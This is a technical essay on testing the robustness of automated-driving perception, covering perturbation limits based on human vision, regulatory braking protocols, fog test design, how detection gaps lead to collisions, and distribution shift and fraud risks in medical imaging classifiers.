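A tester who can produce realistic fog still has to decide how thick to make it. An unsafe system passes if the fog is too thin, but if it is too thick, every system fails and testers can't tell good systems from bad ones. Testers can base the limit on human vision, on what a careful driver could foresee and prevent, or on a published protocol.

### What people can still recognise

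Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, start from the principle that an image change which doesn't affect people's judgement shouldn't affect a model's either. To compare frost with blur, they needed a common scale. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a measure of how much of the original picture's information survives, and defined the visual change as

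$$\Delta_v=1-\mathrm{VIF}$$

$\Delta_v$ is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the picture. A value near 1 means little of the original information is left.

They then wrote two requirements. Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy on the original images and $A(t)$ its accuracy on altered images with a visual change of at most $t$. Let $S(t)$ be the share of those altered images that get the same answer as their originals. The model must satisfy

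$$A(t_c)\ge A_0,\qquad S(t_p)\ge S(\epsilon)$$

Under the first condition, correctness-preservation, accuracy must not drop for changes up to $t_c$, the limit of what people tolerate. Under the second, prediction-preservation, the model's answers must stay as consistent for changes up to $t_p$ as they are for the mildest changes, those up to $\epsilon$. Checking the second condition doesn't require correct labels, so a manufacturer could use unlabelled footage from its own cars.

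To find $t_c$ and $t_p$, Hu and colleagues showed pictures to about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then the participant chose "car" or "not car". They tested eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each, and five people judged every image. They sorted the pairs by visual change, fitted a smooth curve to people's performance, and used a statistical test to find where it dropped significantly.

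| Change | Limit for correctness, $t_c$ | Limit for consistency, $t_p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People's answers became less consistent at much smaller changes in contrast than those that lowered their accuracy. This can happen when about as many wrong answers become right as right answers become wrong. The limits also depend on the pictures. The frost limit for correctness was only 0.61 for the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10.

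None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. That sounds worse than it is. With Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points of accuracy, with a standard error of 0.61 points. To pass, the upper end of the confidence interval had to be zero or lower, and it was

$$0.45+1.645\times0.61\approx1.45$$

Under this rule, a model that truly lost nothing would still fail about 95% of the time. A manufacturer should instead state how much loss it will accept. If it accepted a loss of two points, ResNet-50 would pass. Other failures were too large for the rule to explain. For example, one model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes that people tolerated.

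### Where human vision is the wrong limit

People see badly in the dark, so a limit based on human vision would leave out some of the conditions in which most US pedestrian deaths happen. A car with radar or an infrared camera should do better than its driver in the dark. The 200-millisecond glimpse also makes the limit more lenient, since a driver can watch the road for several seconds. But the participants knew they were looking for a car, which makes the limit stricter than one based on drivers surprised by an obstacle.

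Human vision can also set a limit that no model could meet. This can happen if the limit is based on what drivers see through a windscreen. A driver may shade their eyes and make out a pedestrian beside a low sun while the camera's pixels are saturated. The experiment avoided this problem because people and models saw the same image files, so anything a person recognised was present in the pixels.

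A tester can find out which problem a system has by asking people to look for a pedestrian both at the scene and in the recording. If they find the pedestrian in the recording and the model doesn't, engineers should work on the model. If they find the pedestrian only at the scene, the car needs a better camera or another sensor. Until it has one, the tester can only require the system to detect that its images are degraded.

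Another drawback of a frost limit of 0.84 is that nobody can look up how often frost that bad occurs. For fog, a tester could avoid this problem by photographing pedestrians at measured visibilities and finding the visibility, in metres, at which people begin to miss them in the photographs.

### What a careful driver could foresee and prevent

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations says that automated vehicles must not cause injuries or deaths that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association treats these as separate questions, which gives four cases:

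| | Preventable | Not preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | The system must avoid the accident | The system must reduce the harm |
| Not foreseeable | Engineers collect such cases and improve the system | Insurance and other social measures deal with the loss |

Only foreseeable and preventable events count towards the safety evaluation. The association wrote its framework for systems that take over the driving, but a maker of automatic emergency braking (AEB) can use the same method.

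To decide which collisions are preventable, the association uses a "competent and careful" driver, who has the necessary skill, obeys the law and stays attentive. Engineers model how this driver perceives a risk, decides what to do and operates the car, then run the model in simulation to find which collisions it avoids. An automated system has to do at least as well. The model's figures come from experiments with drivers who were alert and didn't hesitate, so it should outperform many real drivers, who may be distracted.

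Suppose the model driver takes 1.2 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared. In fog that hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away, this driver can stop in time at speeds up to about 70 km/h. At 80 km/h the driver needs 62 metres to stop, so braking can't prevent the collision.

But a careful driver would not drive at 80 km/h in that fog. If a test fixes the speed at 80 km/h and excuses the crash as unpreventable, then the faster a system drives into fog, the fewer crashes count against it. The framework doesn't fully solve this problem, because it leaves some anticipation, such as responding to a lorry whose load looks likely to fall, to competition between manufacturers. A tester can solve it by letting the system choose its own speed as the fog thickens and counting excessive speed as a failure.

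The association uses legal limits or measured frequencies to decide what is foreseeable. Its example of a legal limit is the closure of roads when visibility falls below 50 metres. It takes probable ranges for rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun from environmental records.

The choice of cut-off matters for a large fleet. If the fleet drives 10 million hours a year and the manufacturer leaves only the rarest 0.01% of conditions out of its tests, the cars will still spend 1,000 hours a year in untested conditions. Records also have gaps. A weather station may miss a bank of fog in the next valley, and no station counts pedestrians in reflective strips.

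Test driving is a slow way to fill those gaps. The association cites an estimate that a manufacturer would need to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate safety at 95% confidence, and says that each change to the system would require similar driving again. Incidents and experiments can extend the range faster. Now that IIHS has published its results on reflective strips, for example, no manufacturer can reasonably call that failure unforeseeable.

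### Light and speed in the US rule

A tester who follows a published protocol doesn't have to choose a limit. The US braking rule, FMVSS 127, sets both speed and light level. The speeds in the table below come from *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), and the light levels come from the rule itself.

| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Avoiding a vehicle ahead without contact | Up to 62 mph |
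| Braking for a vehicle ahead | Up to 90 mph |
| Braking for a pedestrian | Up to 45 mph |
| Daylight tests | At least 2,000 lux |
| Dark tests | At most 0.2 lux |

The dark tests are demanding because 0.2 lux is a hundredth of the light level that US guidance recommends for a crosswalk. The rule is much less demanding about weather. It excludes testing in rain or fog, or while driving towards a low sun, so a car could meet it and still fail in the conditions at issue in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla.

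NHTSA may extend the 2029 deadline. On 24 November 2026 it proposed giving major manufacturers until 1 September 2031 and small ones until 1 September 2032 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests had shown that model year 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts it.

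Manufacturers and safety groups disagree about the rule. According to Harris and colleagues, the main industry association says the rule will frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive, and has challenged it in a case on hold since February 2025. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed extension "an unnecessary delay" (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking, which could become more common if manufacturers make their systems more sensitive to pass the dark tests.

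NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer ratings for model year 2026 but postponed this change too, by a year, after manufacturers complained that it hadn't published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025). Despite these delays, manufacturers can already use the rule's light levels and speeds in their own tests.

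### Euro NCAP's varied tests

Any fixed protocol encourages manufacturers to tune their cars to it. The incentive is strong in Europe, where frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points in the 2026 ratings, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*.

Euro NCAP has tried to make tuning harder. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), in force since January and last revised in July, has three tiers. The standard range contains the basic tests. In one, the car turns at 10 to 25 km/h across the path of an oncoming car doing 30, 45 or 60 km/h. The extended range changes only the speeds and the point of impact. The robustness layers add complications meant to resemble real road conditions.

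Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists complications for the laboratories that check manufacturers' performance claims. In the pedestrian tests, the dummy may walk at 8 km/h or start 25% closer to the car's path. The laboratory may park a dark SUV just beyond the crossing point, or place a bin, two bicycles or a pole before it.

Two of the layers provide a useful combined test of darkness and glare. A stationary car faces the test vehicle from the next lane with its low beams on. It is 1.5 to 2.5 metres beyond the pedestrian dummy's path, so the dummy crosses in front of its headlights. Streetlights are also on.

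The list is public, though, and gives most positions to within half a metre or a metre, so a manufacturer can rehearse every layout. It also includes no fog, rain or low sun. A laboratory could make rehearsal less useful by choosing positions, clothing and light levels at random from a published range once the manufacturer has frozen its software. Manufacturers would still know what the test covers but would have to prepare for the whole range.

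### Failures between the levels

The US rule specifies tests at 2,000 lux or more and at 0.2 lux or less. These levels differ by a factor of 10,000, and dusk and most lit streets lie between them. In the IIHS tests, the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10 lux, and the US rule's tests cover neither level.

A car that passes at the lowest and highest severity may still fail in between. Performance need not fall steadily as severity rises, because cars change their own behaviour at certain thresholds. If the headlights switch on automatically at a set brightness, the car may detect pedestrians less reliably at dusk, just before the headlights come on, than at night.

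Degradation detection can have the same effect. Suppose a car slows down when it detects that fog has cut visibility below 60 metres. At 50 metres, it drives slowly enough to stop for a pedestrian. At 80 metres, it keeps its speed and detects the pedestrian too late. The car would pass if it were tested only at 50 metres, although thinner fog is more dangerous for it and probably more common.

The correctness requirement of Hu and colleagues averages over all changes up to the limit, so it could hide a failure at one severity level. The tester should therefore report the results for each level separately.

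The preset severity levels in existing benchmarks are also a risky choice. Hu and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's levels for noise, defocus blur and frost did not cover the full range that people tolerate, while its levels for brightness went beyond that range. They recommend sampling throughout the range instead of using five fixed levels.

### Turning a visibility range into test levels

A robotaxi might drive at up to 50 km/h and have an operational design domain that includes fog with visibility as low as 50 metres. The mild end of the test range can be 1,000 metres, because meteorologists call it fog only when visibility is below that.

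The tester first works out how far away the car has to detect a pedestrian. At 50 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in 20.7 metres. Rounding up to 25 metres leaves a small margin. The share of a pedestrian's contrast that remains at that distance, when visibility is $V$ metres, is

$$C=e^{-3\times25/V}$$

Five equal steps in visibility would put the tests at 50, 288, 525, 763 and 1,000 metres. The remaining contrast would be 22%, 77%, 87%, 91% and 93%, so four of the five tests would be nearly the same and none would fall between 22% and 77%. Equal steps in contrast are more useful. The tester chooses the contrast values and solves for visibility:

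$$V=\frac{75}{\ln(1/C)}$$

| Visibility | Contrast left at 25 metres | To pass, the car must |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 93% | Stop for the pedestrian |
| 263 m | 75% | Stop for the pedestrian |
| 136 m | 58% | Stop for the pedestrian |
| 82 m | 40% | Stop for the pedestrian |
| 50 m | 22% | Stop for the pedestrian |
| 30 m | 8% | Detect that it has left its domain and end the trip safely |

The last row is outside the domain and tests whether the system detects degradation. In the other rows, the car may slow down by itself, but the tester should record its speed because a car that crawls through light fog could cause other crashes.

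The standard suggested for stickers is 29 successful runs in a row, which means 145 runs for the five levels inside the domain. If the car passes at 136 metres and fails at 82, the next test should be at about 104 metres, which is halfway between them in contrast. The tester should still run the 50-metre level after a failure at 82, because a pass there would suggest that the car handles thick fog only by detecting it, and that its threshold for doing so is set too low.

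## When does a perception error become a dangerous action?

The danger of a perception error depends on how long it lasts, how close the hazard is, and how the rest of the software responds to it. A detector can miss a pedestrian in one image and find them in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, without affecting the car. But even a small steering error can take a car out of its lane if it recurs in every image.

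### From detection to braking

After detection, an error can pass through four more stages. Tracking links detections of the same object across frames and estimates its speed. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of radar or lidar. The planner chooses a path and a speed, and the controller turns these into steering and braking.

Tracking absorbs brief misses by predicting where an object should be, but it can turn small position errors into large speed errors. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) used a tracker that calculated speed from an object's last two positions. If these are 0.05 seconds apart and one is wrong by 10 centimetres, the speed is wrong by 2 metres per second, which is faster than most people walk. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but delays the response when a pedestrian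 steps out.

Sensor fusion can make up for a camera's miss, as radar did at close range in the braking system that Dreossi and colleagues simulated. But software that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle will also brake for either sensor's false alarms. If it requires both sensors to agree, a miss by either one prevents braking.

Perception errors about objects that the car will never meet need not affect how it drives. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann et al., 2026) estimated how much braking each error in two driving datasets would demand or cause. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for a critical error. One error that did count as critical was a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds. It would never have caused hard braking, but the unnecessary slowing would have added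 up to 26 km/h.

Each steering command changes the next image, and this feedback loop lets a lane-keeping system correct random errors, but a consistent bias can build up. At 30 km/h, a car whose heading is 1 degree off drifts sideways by about 15 centimetres per second, or 1.5 metres in ten seconds.

### The same miss rate with different results

Suppose a car with a 30-frame-per-second camera approaches a stationary pedestrian at 20 metres per second. In five seconds the camera records 150 images, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 15 of them. The miss rate is 10% whether the misses are scattered or consecutive.

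If the misses are random and the tracker drops an object after five in a row, it loses the pedestrian only about once per hour of continuous viewing. If all 15 misses are consecutive, the car travels 10 metres without a new detection. The tracker drops the pedestrian a third of the way through, and the planner then has no tracked pedestrian to brake for.

For a stationary object, the formula that Kaul and colleagues use for the necessary braking reduces to

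$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-vt)}$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $R$ is the distance to the object and $t$ is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. The table shows the effect of reacting 10 metres late.

| Distance when the gap begins | Braking needed without the gap | Braking needed after the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.1 m/s² | 2.4 m/s² |
| 60 m | 3.7 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |
| 35 m | 6.9 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² |

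Kaul and colleagues take 10 metres per second squared as the limit of emergency braking, so in the last case the car can no longer stop in time.

Scattered misses can still delay the planner's first reaction to an object. Schreier and colleagues used a planner that received an object only after the tracker had followed it for four consecutive frames. If the detector misses the object in a random 10% of frames, it has a 34% chance of missing at least one of the first four, which restarts the count.

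Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how the duration of perception errors affects driving. They replaced the perception software in Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a program that introduced chosen errors, and ran each simulated experiment at least 30 times. When the car followed another vehicle, detecting that vehicle in more frames stopped reducing collisions once it was detected in about 75% of them. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

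A pedestrian crossing the road caused a different problem. The program reported the pedestrian in every frame, so a component-level test that counted detections would have given the system a perfect score. But the tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object and so couldn't estimate their speed. As the chance of losing track approached 50%, the car failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to a fatal 2018 crash involving an experimental self-driving car.

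In another scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car failed even with perfect perception because of a fault in the planner.

### Thirty-two perturbations on stored images and in simulated driving

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, catalogued 38 types of image perturbation from the literature. They dropped five, including rotation and mirror reflection, that could produce invalid driving scenes. They also dropped zoom blur, which took 95.6 milliseconds per image, over the simulation's limit of 33.3. For each of the remaining 32, they set five intensities by eye, stopping just before they could no longer understand the scene.

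The component-level test ran SegFormer, a segmentation model, on stored images from the computer-generated Virtual KITTI dataset. The test score measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. The system-level test used DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. DAVE-2 drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. A drive failed if the car left the road or took more than 200 seconds.

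The table gives averages for each family, calculated from the published results for individual perturbations.

| Family | Segmentation score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 0.50 | 87% | 99% |
| Blur | 0.60 | 91% | 96% |
| Weather, brightness and contrast | 0.63 | 67% | 86% |
| Distortion | 0.58 | 77% | 96% |
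| Shifting and scaling | Not tested | 45% | 55% |
| Graphic patterns | 0.65 | 84% | 82% |
| Colour and tone | 0.61 | 62% | 75% |

Noise lowered segmentation scores the most but had little effect on driving. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the image, cut the segmentation score to 0.41, yet DAVE-2 still completed 96% of drives in one simulator and all of them in the other. Snow left the segmentation score almost unchanged at 0.64, but DAVE-2 completed only 30% of drives with snow in Udacity.

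The segmentation model never controlled a car, so differences between the models or their images, and not only the level of testing, could explain this mismatch. Results also differed between simulators. In Donkey Car, DAVE-2 completed 96% of the drives with snow. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the way each simulator models the car's motion is a likely reason for such differences.

The type of failure also varied. More intense colours caused 27 failures in 50 Donkey Car drives, all because the car ran out of time, so a test that counted only road departures would have missed them. Zigzag lines caused no failures in either simulator, although the car weaved more.

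The researchers then trained both models further on perturbed images and tested them in simulated weather.

| Condition | Segmentation score, before | Segmentation score, after | Drives completed, before | Drives completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.663 | 0.718 | 64% | 78% |
| Fog | 0.365 | 0.520 | 14% | 57% |
| Rain | 0.385 | 0.650 | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | – | – | 35% | 78% |
| Darkest sky | – | – | 50% | 85% |

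(The study prints 5% for the darkest sky before retraining. That is probably a misprint for 50%, because it lists seven failures and its other percentages fit a total of 14 roads.)

The gains are large, but retraining also exposed the models to new scenes and roads. The study did not include models retrained on the same scenes and roads without perturbations, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the perturbations. The improvement in normal conditions suggests that the extra training data helped. Retraining made the driving less smooth in most conditions.

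### How often do stored images mislead?

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested the same three steering networks on stored images and in simulated driving, using 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed on stored images if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. It passed in simulated driving if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

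The stored-image and driving tests disagreed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of scenarios for the three networks. In total, the networks passed on stored images 194 times but failed in driving in 150 of those cases (77%), so a pass on stored images was little evidence that a network would drive safely. A failure was strong evidence of a problem, since 74 of the 76 failures on stored images were also failures in driving. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, and the car still drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), found less disagreement, 44% and 34% for two networks, but in every such case the network passed on stored images and failed in driving.

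Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, argue that averaging the error over a whole drive causes much of this disagreement. If the steering error is 5 degrees for the three seconds before a crash and 0.5 degrees for the other 57 seconds of a one-minute drive, the average is about 0.7 degrees, which would easily pass a test.

They repeated the comparison with two networks. When they averaged over whole drives, the offline test missed 20 of 36 failures in simulation. When they looked only at the three seconds before each failure and matched the images more carefully, it missed two. On a small physical car, the refined method again missed two of 36 failures, but also raised nine false alarms in 36 stretches of normal driving.

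This shows that the errors are usually visible in the images, but a tester can choose those three seconds only after running a system-level test to find where the car failed. With stored images alone, the tester could score the worst three seconds of every recording. That would probably raise more false alarms, but the study did not measure how many.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compared prediction error with driving score across 82 variants of a driving model in the CARLA simulator. Two established measures of prediction error had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to images where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69.

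Schreier and colleagues found a closer match for object detection. They ran 16 lidar-based detectors in the same driving software, and average precision, the standard detection score, had a correlation of 0.81 with driving performance and 0.90 with the number of collisions. Detection errors pass through a tracker and a planner, which can absorb some of them, whereas errors in a steering command move the car directly. The researchers also calculated the detection scores from data recorded on the same drives, so the scores covered exactly the scenes the cars encountered, which a stored dataset would not do.

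Testing on stored images is still useful for screening. Schreier and colleagues took about four minutes to score a detector this way and three days to drive with it in the simulator. A manufacturer can use the faster test to reject weak models, but it needs system-level tests to approve a model.

### Which metrics to use

According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires at least false negative and false positive rates as evidence that perception works. These rates can't distinguish 15 scattered misses from 15 in a row. The following measures add information that these rates omit.

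| Metric | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Longest gap in detection, in seconds and metres | Whether tracking can bridge the misses |
| Distance at first stable detection | How much room the car has to brake |
| Identity switches and speed error | Whether the planner can predict a crossing pedestrian's path |
| Peak braking demanded by a missed object | Whether a miss happened where it mattered |
| Speed lost to phantom objects | The cost of false alarms |
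| Collision rate and impact speed | What the whole system did |

An identity switch occurs when the tracker mistakes a tracked object for a new one, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that such inconsistency can have severe consequences. Testers need a rule for when a gap counts as persistent. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) counts a false detection as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 frames at 30 frames per second, based on a critical reaction time of about half a second.

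A tester who can use only a detection score should give more weight to nearby objects. In tests by Schreier and colleagues, this weighting raised the score's correlation with collisions from 0.90 to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with overall driving performance because it gives better scores to cautious cars that complete less of their route.

Another option is to score a detector by how much its errors change the planner's output. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, found that people sided with their score in 79% of cases where it disagreed with standard scores. But Schreier and colleagues tried two simpler scores of this kind, and both predicted collisions less well than average precision did. Such scores also depend on the planner, so a manufacturer would have to recalculate them after changing the planner.

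### How a system detects that its camera is impaired

When fog or mud hides a pedestrian completely, the system depends on degradation detection, which engineers can build in several ways.

The simplest checks use the image itself. Software can measure sharpness, contrast and the share of saturated pixels, or look for a patch that stays the same while the road moves behind it, as mud on a lens would. These checks can raise a false alarm on an empty road under fresh snow, which has little contrast even in clear air, and they may miss a small patch of fog.

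The system can also compare the camera's output with radar or with the camera's own earlier detections. If radar detects a vehicle 60 metres ahead and the camera does not, or if the camera suddenly stops detecting lane lines beyond 20 metres, the camera's view may be impaired. On an empty, unmarked road, though, there may be nothing to compare.

A third method learns from past errors. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, train a monitor on records of the conditions in which a vision model was right or wrong. It groups similar conditions around a typical example, such as a clear day on a city street with a certain image contrast, and calculates the error rate for each group. They add a margin for small samples:

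$$\Delta=z\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the error rate, $n$ is the number of images and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the model was wrong in 2% of 400 images, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, so the manufacturer should plan for an error rate of up to 3.4%. The monitor needs new data when the vision model changes, and it may misjudge conditions that its training data did not include.

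Every such detector must trade safety against availability. Suppose a camera is impaired for 1% of driving time, and the detector catches 95% of impaired minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of good ones. In 10,000 minutes, it will give 95 correct alerts and 99 false ones. Drivers may start to ignore a warning that is wrong about half the time. If the manufacturer makes the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real impairments.

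### A warning has to leave time to respond

Recognising the impairment is only the first step. If the car relies on the driver to brake, the distance it covers between losing its view and stopping is

$$D=v(t_r+t_w+t_d)+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $t_r$ is the time to recognise the problem, $t_w$ is the time to issue the warning and $t_d$ is the time the driver takes to respond. At 20 metres per second, with times of 1, 0.5 and 2.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 109 metres. If recognition takes 3 seconds, it needs 149 metres. Both systems recognise the problem, so a test that recorded only recognition would score them equally.

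In fog that hides a stationary car until it is 50 metres away, neither system leaves enough room to stop. The system has to recognise the fog earlier, or slow the car by itself as soon as it recognises the fog. NHTSA's Tesla investigation concerns missing and late warnings about poor visibility.

A test of degradation detection should record when the view became impaired, when the system detected it, when the driver could see or hear the warning, and when the car began to slow. It should include cases where the driver doesn't respond. The tester should introduce the fog or dirt both suddenly and gradually, since software designed to detect abrupt changes may miss a lens that gets dirty over an hour. The tester also needs long drives in good conditions to count false alarms.

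### When radar and lidar help

Radar and lidar send out their own signals, so they work in the dark. In Brödermann's tests, radar, lidar and an event camera made up for what the ordinary camera lost at night. Radar is also unaffected by low sun, although strong sunlight can add noise to lidar.

Fog weakens lidar signals much more than radar signals. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so it loses little strength over the distances that matter for braking. Lidar uses near-infrared light, which fog scatters much as it scatters visible light, and the pulse has to cross the fog twice. When visibility is 100 metres, a lidar receives only about 5% as much light from a pedestrian 50 metres away as it would in clear air. Adding lidar for night driving may therefore not solve the problem of fog.

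Radar measures distance and speed well, but it usually captures an object's shape and sideways position less precisely than a camera does. A pedestrian also reflects radar more weakly than a metal vehicle does, so a parked car can mask a person standing beside it.

Some conditions impair several sensors at once. Slush or ice can cover the camera, the radar and the lidar. Heavy snow and spray weaken the light that reaches the camera and the lidar, and wet snow on a radar's cover can weaken its signal too. A parked van that hides a child from the camera and the lidar usually hides the child from the radar too.

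These shared causes can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 2% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 0.04% of the time. But if half of each sensor's misses happen because slush has covered both, they miss the same pedestrian about 1% of the time, 25 times as often. Testing each sensor separately would show a 2% miss rate in both cases, so the tester has to expose all the sensors to slush, spray and heavy snow at the same time and count the pedestrians that every sensor misses.

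## Do the same perturbations matter outside road vehicles?

Slush and spray matter for cars because they drive outdoors in winter. They don't affect a hospital slide scanner, but its images change when the laboratory switches to a different stain. A tester can identify the important families of perturbations for any use by asking what the camera is, what surrounds it and who would gain from an error.

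### Stains and scanners in pathology

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin slices of tissue, stained to make the cells visible. Many hospitals now scan these slides so that software can analyse them too. Staining procedures, fluids and scanners vary between hospitals. In sample images from *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), the same type of tissue is markedly more purple in slides from one Dutch hospital than in those from another.

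Many pathology tools build on foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features for a smaller model to use. De Jong and colleagues examined ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that, for nine of the ten, the features could be used to identify the hospital an image came from with 93% to 99% accuracy.

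A diagnostic tool built on such features can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. Suppose half the training slides come from a specialist centre where 80% show cancer, and half from a screening clinic where 10% do. A model that labels every slide from the centre "cancer" and every slide from the clinic "healthy" is right 85% of the time. At a third hospital, where half the slides show cancer, a model that gives every slide the same label is right only half the time.

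In a larger study, Kömen and colleagues compared 20 foundation models on slides from 34 medical centres. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the models' robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and that none was fully robust. Standardising the slides' colours and correcting the features for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drops in performance, even when combined. The scores describe features rather than diagnoses, so they don't show how many patients would get a wrong result.

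A new scanner can cause errors that AUC, the usual accuracy score, doesn't reveal. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The models' calibration shifted, but their AUC stayed largely the same. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random diseased slide a higher score than a random healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores.

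Suppose a tool flags slides that score 0.5 or more. On the old scanner, cancers score between 0.6 and 0.9 and healthy slides between 0.2 and 0.4. If the new scanner lowers every score by 0.2, every cancer still scores higher than every healthy slide, so the AUC is still perfect. But the tool now misses every cancer that used to score below 0.7. A hospital can find this problem by scanning the same slides on both machines, keeping the threshold fixed and counting the decisions that change.

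Compression is easier to test. Slide scans can contain billions of pixels, so hospitals often compress them in a way that discards fine detail. Because software causes this perturbation in real use, a tester can reproduce it exactly, unlike fog, by applying the hospital's own compression settings to stored slides.

Patient positioning is harder to imitate. An X-ray taken from the front, as is common for patients who can't leave their beds, makes the heart look larger than it does in the standard view from behind. Rotating or stretching a stored X-ray doesn't reproduce this difference, so the tester needs real X-rays of both kinds.

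### Billing as a motive for attacks

Samuel Finlayson, who studied attacks on medical software at Harvard and MIT, is more concerned about attacks made for money than attacks meant to harm patients. Hardly anyone gains from a wrong cancer diagnosis, and he told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that "there's way more effective ways to kill a person". In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that US insurers increasingly use software to approve claims, and that some doctors already bill for more expensive services than they provided.

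The researchers' main example is an insurer that pays for removing a mole only if an image classifier rates it as malignant. Someone could alter the photo so that the insurer pays, and the researchers had shown that this was technically possible. A classifier was more than 99% confident that a photographed mole was benign, but after an invisible change to the pixels it was 100% confident that the mole was malignant.

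Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start by submitting photographs of other patients' moles, and to turn to computed pixel changes only after insurers begin checking that each photograph shows the right patient. Such fraud is hard to prove because experts often disagree about borderline moles.

The argument is convincing about motive but weaker about method. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. A dishonest clinic also has an easier option, which follows from their remark that a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. It could photograph the same benign mole 20 times and submit the picture with the highest score. If each photograph has an independent 5% chance of a "malignant" result, the chance that at least one succeeds is

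$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it, which would expose later editing. But the 20 photographs are all unedited, so their fingerprints would match. To prevent this fraud, an insurer would also need a record of every photograph taken, or a classifier whose answer barely changes with angle and lighting. Testing the classifier under natural changes in angle and lighting would therefore help against this fraud as well as honest mistakes.

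A doctor might also alter a record for a less selfish reason, such as getting a painkiller approved for a patient who needs it. A company running a drug trial might alter the images taken after treatment. Test plans for tools used to approve treatments or assess trial results should therefore include deliberate manipulation, whereas a tool that only helps a pathologist find tumours mainly needs testing across different stains and scanners.

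### A runway from six kilometres away

Aircraft cameras have to work at much greater distances than car cameras. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 110,000 computer-generated images for runway detection, covers approaches from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the runway. Its images are 1,024 pixels wide and span 60 degrees, so a 45-metre-wide runway appears about 7 pixels wide at the farthest distance and 143 at the nearest.

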